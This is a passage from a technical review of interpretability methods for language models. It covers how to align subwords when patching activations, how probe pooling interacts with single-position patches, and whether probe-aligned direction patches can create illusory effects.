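A matched pair such as "uphold" and "upholds" may not line up even though they differ by a single letter. The simplest solution is to discard such pairs. Mo and colleagues kept only sets in which the drug names and the full prompts had the same length in all versions, and in which the model clearly distinguished the real drug from the fully invented name. That left 168 sets, covering 56 of the 655 endings on their list. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with damaged text,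 also excludes every example whose length changes. It patches only texts with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting or inserting words always shifts positions.

Discarding pairs in which either form is split into several subwords makes the remaining comparisons clean, but any conclusion would then be based only on words that are single subwords. For singular and plural verbs, it would remove "uphold" and other verbs with only one of the two forms in the vocabulary, and leave mostly common verbs.

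Aligning the words at their last subwords keeps more pairs. In the translation experiments, the transfer worked well even though the source and target words came from different languages and the prompts could differ in length. However, if the state at "men" replaces the one at the last subword of "alpaca", the states at "al" and "p" remain, and later words can still attend to them. A weak effect could then mean either that the model doesn't use the patched state or that it also uses the states at "al" and "p". Patching from "alpacas" to "man" leaves no part of the target word behind, but it omits whatever the model would have used from "al" and "p". Running the patch in both directions gives some indication of how much the earlier subwords matter.

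A third option is to patch the whole span of the word, which requires a rule for matching three states with two. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes such a rule for long prompts with fixed headings. It matches the headings first and spaces the positions between them proportionally. If two headings are at positions a and b in the source and at a′ and b′ in the target, source position i goes to

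i′ = a′ + (i − a)(b′ − a′)/(b − a)

rounded to a whole number. This is reasonable for a paragraph, where a shift of one position usually stays within the same phrase. Within a word it has no such justification. Suppose three subwords at positions 21 to 23 have to fit into positions 21 and 22, with headings at 20 and 24 in the source and at 20 and 23 in the target. The formula gives 20.75, 21.5 and 22.25, so the middle subword has to share a position with one of its neighbours, and only one of the two states can be written there.

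*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) also uses spans, but to make results comparable across sentences of different lengths. It divides each sentence into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and adds up the estimated effects of patching within each span. This method doesn't determine which state to copy where when the source and target words differ in length. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel when they are added. When Haklay and colleagues summed over all positions in GPT-2 Small, cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% for ordinary variation between samples. The same could happen on a smaller scale within a long word.

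Experimenters could also line up the positions by artificially splitting the shorter word until both words have the same number of subwords, as Busigin and Pinter did for other reasons. "Men" might become "m" and "en". The experimenter must first check that the model still treats the pieces as the word, since a cut like "advance" + "d" would invalidate the comparison. Artificial splitting also tests the model on a split that would rarely occur in practice.

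### When the state comes from another position

Unequal words usually force the experimenter to copy a state from one position number to another. If the source word ends at position 5 and the target word at position 3, the patch may carry over the information "position 5" together with the word. In GPT-2 this is certain at the embedding. As Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it, the state at position i is

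xᵢ = emb(tᵢ) + pos(i) + the outputs of all earlier components at i

where emb(tᵢ) is the embedding of the subword and pos(i) is the learned vector for the position. A state copied from position 5 to position 3 includes pos(5). Heads that locate a word by its position may then miss it or confuse it with another, and the patch could fail even though the model uses the information being tested.

Rotary encodings reduce the problem but don't remove it. The model applies the rotation inside the attention block for the state's current position, so a moved state gets the new position there. But the state already contains some positional information from earlier layers. When Wang gave rotary models random subwords and averaged the states at each position halfway through the network, the averages differed between positions. In three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, deleting two directions chosen because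 they were more sensitive to position than to word identity removed 82 to 96% of the ability to continue a repeated random sequence. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, so some of the lost ability may be due to general damage.

Some designs shift every position by the same amount. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a sequence of m trained vectors in front of the prompt, which changes how a model judges a logical argument. The patch copies the state at position i of the ordinary prompt to position i + m of the altered one, so each state goes to the same word it came from. In 24 cases with a Gemma model, copying all the prompt's states at one layer undid 78.6% of the change, while copying only those at the words of the argument undid almost nothing. The first result shows that states can still work after a shift. Patching the whole prompt may disrupt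 the model less than patching one word, though, because the copied states keep their distances from each other.

The simplest way to avoid a shift is to lengthen the sentence with the shorter word. Two neutral subwords placed before "man" would bring it to the same position as the last subword of "alpacas" in the other sentence. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can measure the effect of the shift separately by running the target sentence again with a few neutral subwords in front and copying the state at "man" from that run into the original. The word and its grammatical number are the same in both runs, so any change in the verb comes from the shift or from the added words.

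## When the probe pools several subwords and the patch changes one

A patch at the last subword of "alpacas" replaces one state, but many probes read a word from all of its states. *Where meaning lives* (2026), for example, probes ten language models for properties of words that psychologists study, and averages the states of any word that the tokenizer splits. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models at the last subword only, though they add that this may not be the best choice for models that read from left to right. If a probe reads an average and the patch changes only one of the averaged states, the two test partly different things.

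### Pooling methods

Pooling combines the states of a word's subwords into a single vector, which the probe takes as input. Let h₁, …, hₘ be the states of a word's m subwords at one layer.

| Method | Input to the probe |
|---|---|
| First | h₁ |
| Last | hₘ |
| Mean | (1/m) Σⱼ hⱼ |
| Max | For each dimension d, the largest of h₁,d, …, hₘ,d |
| Attention | Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(v · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(v · hₖ) |

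In attention pooling, the experimenter trains the vector v together with the probe. The weights aⱼ are positive, add up to one, and are unrelated to the model's own attention heads. Some papers use "max pooling" for a different operation, which computes the probe's score at every subword and keeps the highest. Sum pooling, which Brinkmann and colleagues used over whole inputs, is the mean without the division by m.

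### Which method reads the most

In the most detailed comparison within words, *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) compared nine pooling methods on mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual models with bidirectional attention. They trained small probes with one hidden layer on 14 tasks about word forms in six languages, and on parts of speech and named entities in nine languages. The table gives the accuracy (%) for some of the word-form tasks in the sixth of mBERT's twelve layers.

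| Task | First | Last | Mean | Max | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case (12 values) | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Czech adjective gender (3 values) | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| German noun gender (3 values) | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| English verb form (4 values) | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Arabic noun case (3 values) | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 75.5 |

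Attention pooling did best across the word-form tasks, and it weighted the last subword most heavily for more than 80% of words. The last subword did better than the first on every word-form task except Arabic case. In the Czech task, averaging the subwords scored 14 points lower than using the last one alone, presumably because the ending marks gender and averaging dilutes that information. The first subword did badly even though it could attend to the ending. It can't do so in a left-to-right model, so the gap between the first and last subwords should be at least as large there.

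The choice mattered less for the other two kinds of task. For parts of speech, the first subword was again the worst choice, but usually by a point or less (Korean was the main exception). For named entities, the methods hardly differed. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on models for Latin, cites earlier work on word forms that found similarly small differences: 80.16% with the last subword, 79.36% with the first and 77.64% with the mean.

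Which subword is most useful depends on the property and the language. In *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*, Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on English to find words that report events. English "attacked" splits into "attack" and "ed", with the meaning in the first piece, while the Arabic word for "and he attacked" splits into "and" and "he attacked". When they tested on Arabic, the F1 score was 42.0 out of 100 with the first subword, 53.3 with the last and 58.0 with attention pooling. When they tested on Korean, it was 65.4 with the first subword and 40.4 with the last. When they trained and tested in the same language, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank to 2.5 points for Arabic and 3.3 for Korean. A classifier can evidently adapt to most pooling methods if its training words split the same way as its test words.

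*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the largest comparison of pooling methods for left-to-right models. It tests 19 methods on 17 properties of texts, such as academic tone, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most of the texts are 300 to 500 subwords long, so the methods pool over a passage rather than a single word. The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it (0.5 is guessing). Averaged across models and properties, mean pooling scored 0.7700, the last subword of the passage 0.7640 and max pooling 0.7475. The method closest to the question here, averaging only the final subword of each word, scored 0.7688.

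The highest score, 0.7799, came from a "hierarchical" method that divides a passage into four equal parts, averages each part and then averages the four results. For passages this long, that is almost exactly the plain mean, so the formula can hardly explain a lead of 0.01. Two other methods have the same formula in the paper, which takes the first state, yet they scored 0.50 and 0.66. The code must differ from the published definitions somewhere, so gaps of 0.01 or less, including the one between mean and last, don't mean much. Agarwal reports that the hierarchical method beats the last subword by a larger margin, 0.042 to 0.113, on properties of medium difficulty.

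Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a smaller comparison on three models of similar size. Averaging over a whole answer instead of reading its last subword lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016. Averaging over a whole review raised it for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, although none of these gains was significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review.

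A probe that averages a word's subwords can be about as accurate as one that reads only the last subword, so you can't tell from its accuracy where in the word the information is. This matters when an experimenter patches a single position.

### How far one patch moves a pooled probe

A linear probe on the mean computes

score = w · (1/m) Σⱼ hⱼ + b = (1/m) Σⱼ (w · hⱼ) + b

so its score is the average of the projections w · hⱼ of the separate states, plus a constant. Suppose a patch replaces the state tₖ at the target's k-th subword with the source's state sₖ. The other states at that layer stay as they were, and the score changes by

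w · (sₖ − tₖ) / m

where m is the number of subwords in the target word. The same change in one state moves the score half as far in a word of six subwords as in a word of three.

For example, if a word has three subwords and b is zero, the target's projections might be −2, −1 and 0. Their mean is −1, so the probe predicts "singular". The source's projections might be 2, 1 and 3, with a mean of 2, so the probe predicts "plural".

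| Patch at | Projections after the patch | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| No subword | −2, −1, 0 | −1 |
| First subword | 2, −1, 0 | 0.33 |
| Middle subword | −2, 1, 0 | −0.33 |
| Last subword | −2, −1, 3 | 0 |
| All three | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |

Patching the last subword moves the probe's score from −1 to 0, which is a third of the way to the source's score and exactly on the border between singular and plural. If the model still changes its verb from "is" to "are", the state at the last subword was enough to cause the change, and the model didn't need the average that the probe reads to score as plural. It may use only the last subword's part of that average.

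If the verb stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not use what the probe reads, or it may use it, but a third of the full change may be too little to switch the verb. The model may also get number from the first two subwords, which still have the target's states. A null result from this patch is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the pooled representation.

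The opposite case is a label that the probe can read only at the first subword, as might happen with "attack" and "ed" in an early layer. Suppose the target's projections are −6, 0 and 0 and the source's are 6, 0 and 0. The means are −2 and 2, but a patch at the last subword changes the score by (0 − 0)/3 = 0. If the output doesn't change either, the experiment hasn't tested the probed representation, because the patch didn't alter it. If the output does change, the model responded to something at the last subword that the probe doesn't read there, so the effect is not evidence that the model uses the probed representation, however accurate the probe is.

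The mismatch disappears for pairs such as "alpaca" and "alpacas", whose states differ only at the last subword, because patching that subword gives the pooled probe the same score as the source. The numbers in the table can arise only with a pair that differs earlier, such as "one alpaca" and "many alpacas", where attention can carry information about grammatical number from the preceding word to "al" and "p".

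An experimenter can check this before running any patch by computing the share of the probe's gap that lies at subword k:

share = w · (sₖ − tₖ) / Σⱼ w · (sⱼ − tⱼ)

This formula assumes that the two words have the same number of subwords. In the table, the share of the last subword is 3/9. The patch tests nearly everything the probe reads when the share is near 1, and almost none of it when the share is near 0.

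With attention or max pooling, the experimenter has to recompute the pooled vector to find out how far a patch moves the score. In attention pooling, the weights depend on the states, so a patch changes both the patched subword's projection and the weight of every subword. In max pooling, a patch changes the pooled vector only in dimensions where the old or new state has the largest value among the subwords.

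### Matching the probe to the patch

The simplest remedy is to train a separate probe on the states at the subword and layer of the patch, so that the patch changes the probe's entire input. Applying the pooled probe's weights to the single state is less reliable, because a direction that separates two classes at one position may not do so at another. When Sadeghi and Becker took a direction fitted at the last subword of a text, applied it at every subword and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell by 0.043 to 0.101 in all six combinations of model and property. They attribute the drop to the direction not transferring, though taking the maximum may account for part of it.

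The new probe may also find a different direction from the pooled probe. A successful patch would then support only a claim about the new probe. If the new probe fails where the pooled probe succeeded, the property is probably not linearly readable at that subword, and the patch should go elsewhere.

If the claim is about the pooled representation, the experimenter should patch all the word's subwords at the same layer. The probe's score then matches the source's by definition, whichever pooling method it uses. Patching them all also prevents later layers from recovering the target's value from subwords that a single-subword patch would leave unchanged.

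Patching several positions can have a much larger effect than patching one. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), the source and target each had their own random table of rules, so a successful patch had to produce the wrong answer that the target's table gives for the source's value. Patching the last position of the question gave a flip rate of 0.025, which was within noise, while patching twelve positions gave 0.34. The single patch did measurably shift the scores of the two answers toward the predicted one, so the state carried some of the information, but too little to change the choice. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, patching three positions together recovered 0.92 to 1.06 of the gap in five models, more than patching any one or two of them. Those positions belong to different words, though, and neither experiment concerns the subwords of one word.

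A patch over the whole word doesn't show which subword the model uses, and it carries over more unrelated information than a patch at one position. It also needs source and target words with equal numbers of subwords. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) goes further and replaces every state from the start of the text up to a chosen position. This can show where information moves along the text, but it can't isolate a single word.

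*Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies how models process tone of voice in recordings. Patching every position at one layer should have reproduced the source's output, but it did not do so reliably and sometimes shifted the output the wrong way. The paper attributes this to the large number of replaced states. More likely, the positions in the two recordings didn't correspond or the procedure had a fault.

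A third remedy is to probe higher layers after the patch, using a probe trained for each layer. This shows whether the change lasts, whereas probing the patched layer only confirms the arithmetic above. If the patch is at the last subword, the causal mask keeps the earlier subwords at the target's values in every layer, so the pooled score may never reach the source's. If the patch is at the first subword, attention can carry the change to the later ones, and the pooled score may rise from layer to layer.

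Running the probe again after a patch doesn't show that the model's output depends on what the probe reads. Li and Subramani added the average difference between two word forms, such as "-ed" and "-ing", to a word's state and found that their classifier often changed its label. They list as a limitation that they measured the classifier and not the model's output. A classifier that reads the layer where the vector was added will change its label if the vector is large enough, whatever the later layers do, so the experimenter still has to measure the verb in the model's output.

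### Writing the mean into one position

A patch can instead write the source word's mean state, which is what the probe read, into the target's last subword. In the example, the source's mean has a projection of 2, so the target's subwords then have projections of −2, −1 and 2, with a mean of −0.33. This is further from the source's score than the 0 reached by the ordinary patch at that subword. Raising the pooled score to 2 through the last subword alone would require a projection of 9 there, three times the source's own value at that subword.

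The mean is also not a state that the model computed at any position. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, describe each state as a vector μ shared by all positions plus an individual part, and derive that the mean of m states is

h̄ = μ + (σ/√m) ε

where σ is the size of the individual parts and ε is random variation. Averaging keeps the shared vector and shrinks what distinguishes one state from another, to about 58% of its size for three subwords. The subwords of one word are not independent, as the formula assumes, so the real reduction is probably smaller. But the later layers would still receive a weakened mixture of the finished word and its fragments, and a failed patch might be due to that.

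There is some evidence that a model can use such an average. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, put the state of a name into a model's input and had the model write the name out. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly from the state at the last subword, and averaging the states of all the name's subwords helped. However, they had trained an extra input vector to make the model do this, so their result shows that the average contains much of the name, but not that the layers above would normally use it in the middle of a sentence.

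### When the number of subwords gives away the label

A pooled probe can also succeed by detecting how many subwords a word has. If many singular verbs in the training data have more subwords than their plural forms, as "upholds" does in Pythia, a probe could label verbs fairly well from the number of subwords.

The mean makes this information available to a linear probe if first subwords differ systematically from later ones, which they do, since most first subwords begin with a space. Suppose the average state is f at first subwords and c at later ones. The expected mean for a word of m subwords is then

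(f + (m − 1)c) / m = c + (f − c)/m

so its projection onto f − c changes with 1/m. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) points out the same effect in BERT, where the first subword counts for less in the average as the number of subwords grows. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) found that BERT's averaged word vectors form clusters by number of subwords, mainly in the shallow layers.

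Nonlinear measures can reflect the number of subwords even when first and later subwords don't differ. Averaging shrinks the parts specific to individual subwords, so the means of longer texts are more alike. Mitra and Kumar found that the ratio of two programs' lengths explained 52 to 75% of the variation in a measure of how close other programming languages are to Python.

The problem remains when the probe reads only the last subword. Nanda's probe, for example, may have relied on the space that marks a one-subword word. The state may also contain the word's length in letters. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) probed for this length in five model families and found three distinct patterns across the layers.

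This confound can make a patching result misleading. Suppose the probe has learned only to count subwords, and the experimenter patches between two nouns with the same number of subwords. The patch transfers grammatical number and the verb changes, so the probe seems to have identified what the model uses. Requiring the probe to classify both inputs correctly would reveal the error, because a probe that only counts subwords must give both nouns the same label.

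The first check during training is to predict the label from the number of subwords alone. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) shows how well this can work for sentences. Its probes estimate how many separate propositions a sentence contains. The number of subwords correlated with the right answer at 0.81, better than two of the three probes. When the researchers controlled for length statistically, that correlation fell to about zero, while the probes still correlated at 0.40 to 0.49. The probes also ranked 67 to 71% of pairs correctly when both sentences had the same length, where guessing would give 50%. These controls showed that the probes had found something besides length, which the original correlations could not show.

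Using only words with the same number of subwords is a stricter test. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) repeats its experiments on words of exactly two subwords, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) does so on words of one. Both found much the same results as before. For a study of split words, two or three subwords are the better choice, because words of one subword are not split. An experimenter can also keep all the words and balance the labels for each number of subwords, so that half of the two-subword words and half of the three-subword words are plural.

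The number of subwords in a word correlates with other properties that these checks may not control for. Rare words split more often, and Li and Subramani found that their probes made most of their errors on rare words and forms. Longer words also have more letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the number of subwords from the number of letters in a study of how well models find words that meet spelling constraints. Among Qwen models, the number of subwords no longer predicted success once the researchers controlled for the number of letters. A probe that passes the subword check should therefore also be compared with a baseline that uses the word's frequency and number of letters.

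## Replacing the whole state or only the direction the probe reads

In Pythia-70M, a patch from "men" to "man" copies all 512 numbers in the state, while a linear probe for grammatical number at the same subword depends only on the state's component along one direction. If the patch changes "is" to "are", something in the state affected the verb, but possibly something the probe doesn't read. An experimenter can narrow the test by copying only the component along the probe's direction.

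### The probe-aligned patch and its complement

Let w be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to a length of one. The probe-aligned patch is

h′ = h_target + w wᵀ(h_source − h_target)

The product wᵀ(h_source − h_target) is the distance between the two states along w. If the source's projection on w is 3 and the target's is −2, the patch adds 5w to the target's state. This is the smallest change that makes the probe give the target's state the source's score, and it leaves everything at right angles to w as it was.

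The complement patch copies everything except that component:

h″ = h_source − w wᵀ(h_source − h_target)

Here the probe's score stays at the target's value. The changes that the two patches make to the state add up to the change made by the whole-state patch. If the later layers responded linearly, the two patches' effects on the output would also add up to the whole-state patch's effect.

A probe with several classes has one weight vector per class, and the patch replaces the component of the state that lies in the space these vectors span. If P is the projection onto that space, the patched state is h′ = h_target + P(h_source − h_target).

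### A test on multiple-choice questions

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* compares whole-state and probe-aligned patches in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on two sets of questions. Questions in the first set have the form "This object is white. What color is this object?", followed by options such as (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. The second set contains 2,365 school science questions.

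The researchers trained probes on the state at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. They used 90% of the science questions for training and kept the four options of a question together when splitting the data. The probes were weak in early layers and improved through the middle ones. Without retraining, they also picked the right option for every colour question across the middle and late layers.

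The researchers changed the right answer in two ways. In one version, two options swap letters, so "white" keeps its place but becomes option B. In the other, the two texts swap places, so "white" moves to the second line and becomes option B. They then patched the line breaks after both options. A content-aligned patch copies the state after "white" to the line break after "white". A symbol-aligned patch copies the state after option A to the line break after option A, whatever its text.

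The table gives the recovery, which they calculated from the logit of the source's answer alone and not from a difference of two logits.

| Model and change | Alignment | Probe direction | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters swapped | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama, letters swapped | Symbol | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Llama, texts swapped | Content | −0.281 | 0.702 |
| Llama, texts swapped | Symbol | 0.747 | 0.178 |
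| Qwen, letters swapped | Content | 0.047 | 0.760 |
| Qwen, letters swapped | Symbol | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| Qwen, texts swapped | Content | −0.003 | 0.713 |
| Qwen, texts swapped | Symbol | 0.380 | 0.910 |

With symbol alignment, patching one direction at two line breaks closed 38 to 87% of the gap, so the direction affects the models' answers. The researchers infer that it is tied to the option's symbol, because patching it had almost no effect with content alignment. But the probe reads whether an option is correct, and "white" is correct in both prompts. Content alignment therefore replaces one value for "correct" with another, which changes almost nothing. The results would look much the same if the direction marked an option as right or wrong regardless of its symbol.

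The whole-state patches with content alignment worked well even though the probed variable had the same value in both runs, so their effect must come mostly from other information in the state. That information is probably the letter, because when the letters were swapped, "white" was on the same line in both prompts and only its letter differed. An experimenter who had run only the whole-state patch might have attributed this effect to the probe's direction.

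In one case, patching the whole state recovered much less than patching only the probe's direction (0.178 against 0.747). The researchers suggest that replacing the whole state at an option with different text creates a mismatch with its surroundings, while changing one direction preserves most of the context. This can't be the full explanation, because symbol alignment also puts the state next to different text when the letters are swapped, yet the whole-state patch recovered 0.937 there in the same model.

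A second, four-class probe predicted which option had won from activations either at the line break after the last option or in the answer prompt, "Answer: (". At the line break, it was accurate in the middle layers. When the researchers reassigned the letters, it still identified the winning option's position there, but no longer its letter. At the opening parenthesis, in late layers, it identified the letter but not the position.

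Patching along this probe's directions had a negligible effect at the line break and a large one at the parenthesis, where recovery exceeded 1. The null result is again predictable for the pairs with swapped letters, because the winning option is in the same position in both prompts. The pairs with swapped texts are a fairer test, and they suggest that the model doesn't rely on this component at the line break. It might still use another component there, or read the states after the individual options instead. A whole-state patch at the same line break would help distinguish these possibilities.

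### When a direction patch activates an unused pathway

A direction patch can also succeed without changing anything the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion.

Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Suppose the source's state is (1, 0) and the target's is (−1, 0). The later layers ignore the first number but would respond to the second, which is zero on all ordinary inputs. Copying the whole state then has no effect on the output. But patching along w = (1, 1)/√2 does. The states differ by (2, 0), which is a distance of √2 along w, so

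h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value that neither run produced, and the later layers respond to it. The runs differ along an axis that doesn't affect the output, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, but the patch changes the output through a normally inactive axis, which they call dormant. The complement patch gives (0, −1), which pushes the output the opposite way. The two effects cancel when the whole state is patched, so that patch has no effect.

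Makelov and colleagues found a close match to this example in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence as Zhang and Nanda. In "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", for example, the right next word is "Mary". The outputs of four attention heads encode whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The source sentence had the two names in the opposite order, so patching in its signal should make the model answer "John".

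To find a direction for the signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS runs the patch on training pairs and adjusts the direction w by gradient descent until the model gives the desired answers, whereas a probe is fitted to labels. They applied DAS at two sites between the signalling and the copying heads, the residual stream and the hidden layer of an MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

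In the table, a value above 100% in the middle column means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Preference for the right name removed (%) | Wrong name predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6 | 54.8 |
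| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without the part that the copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions, which the MLP then projects down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, and replacing the whole hidden layer slightly strengthened the right answer. An earlier post on the same work, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, reports that DAS found an even more effective direction in an MLP with random weights. The direction's existence evidently depended more on the MLP's position in the model than on what the MLP had learned.

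The residual stream is safer because everything that earlier layers have computed at a position has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP's hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues also checked that every direction in this residual-stream state could affect at least one later component. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and confirming them with evidence beyond their effect on the output.

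Some of the risk remains, because the heads that matter for one task may not read a direction even if other heads do.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary inputs also vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have a component along those directions. If so, losing some of the effect when that component is removed does not indicate a fault.

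Wu and colleagues' counterexample is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the sum of 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, which equals x. The third number carries the input to the output. But removing the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector has only 20% of the original effect, so the test rejects a direction that everyone considers genuine.

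The 20% comes from the vector's length, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length one before patching. This restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The formula uses w twice, so rescaling divides the effect by the length squared, and 0.2/0.45² is about 1. The rescaled test isn't much use in this network either, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves a vector pointing the same way and so also passes. Since a network with one output has only one direction that matters, this example can't settle whether the test is sound.

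Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the direction changes only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits because several components often share a task. For example, three components that each removed half of the preference for "Mary" would together change the answer, though none would alone. Wu and colleagues object more convincingly to a further experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The original study trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not have represented anything general.

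The two groups disagree less about the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the learned direction succeeded in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the same title.

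### Random directions and arbitrary labels

The usual control repeats the test with random directions. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of how a vision transformer represents distance, uses ten as a comparison for deleting its probe's direction. For patching, the change along a random direction must be scaled so that it moves the state as far as the probe patch does. Suppose the source and target states are 10 units apart in 512 dimensions and differ by 5 units along the probe's direction. Along a random direction r, they typically differ by only about 10/√512, or 0.44 units. Substituting r for w in the formula would therefore produce a tiny change that would almost certainly have no effect. A fair control adds 5r instead.

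The complement patch uses no random vectors. It changes the rest of the state by the difference between two real inputs' states, but leaves the probe's score at the target's value. If it has nearly the same effect as the whole-state patch, the probe's direction isn't necessary for the transfer.

Random directions are too weak a control for a method such as DAS, which selects a direction for its effect on the output. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted the random-label control for probes to such methods. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 29 grammatical tasks. One task pairs "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", with "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". They fitted directions on 400 examples per task and patched along them in the residual stream, at the last subword of each phrase.

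In the control, the patch had to make the model predict "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. No mechanism for grammar should produce these words, so success would show that the method can force arbitrary outputs.

The table compares five kinds of direction. The mean difference is the average state of one class minus that of the other. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts this difference for how much the states vary within each class. The effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the patch multiplies the odds of the source's word over the target's. Arora and colleagues took the largest effect among the phrases in each layer, then averaged these values over layers and tasks.

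| Direction | Effect, 70M | Effect minus control, 70M | Effect, 6.9B | Effect minus control, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In Pythia-70M, the probe's direction multiplied the odds by about 15, so probes often find something that influences grammar. DAS had a much larger effect, but subtracting the control removed this advantage, and in the largest model DAS fell behind the probe. The probe's values rise after the subtraction because some of its control effects were negative. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training. The random baseline is less informative than it looks because of the problem of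 size described above.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studies how the training objective inflates the effects of learned directions. It compares these effects with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site and the effect of switching the entire input.

### Whether reading and steering favour the same direction

A probe's weights may be a poor direction for changing a state even if the model uses the property. Suppose the average states of plural and singular nouns are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each group, the two numbers have equal variance and a correlation of −0.5. The best linear probe then gives the second number half the weight of the first, because the second helps cancel random variation in the first. Copying the component along this direction from the average plural state into the average singular state changes the singular state from (−1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The second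 number has moved by 0.8, although the groups don't differ in it on average. This is a milder form of the problem in the illusion.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters for steering. They constructed a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes the variation within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adapted to reading the property, and a very large λ gives the plain mean difference. They tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare directions fairly, they chose each strength so that steering changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

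In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best one for reading. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when the layer also varied. The best directions for reading had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, the best reading directions steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference.

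The best direction for reading sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27 to 56% better. This gain disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering test used the same texts. The penalty for using a reading direction wasn't stable either. With the same texts for both, a direction near the best one for reading truthfulness in Gemma steered 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference. The experiments measured shifts in preference, not whether answers changed.

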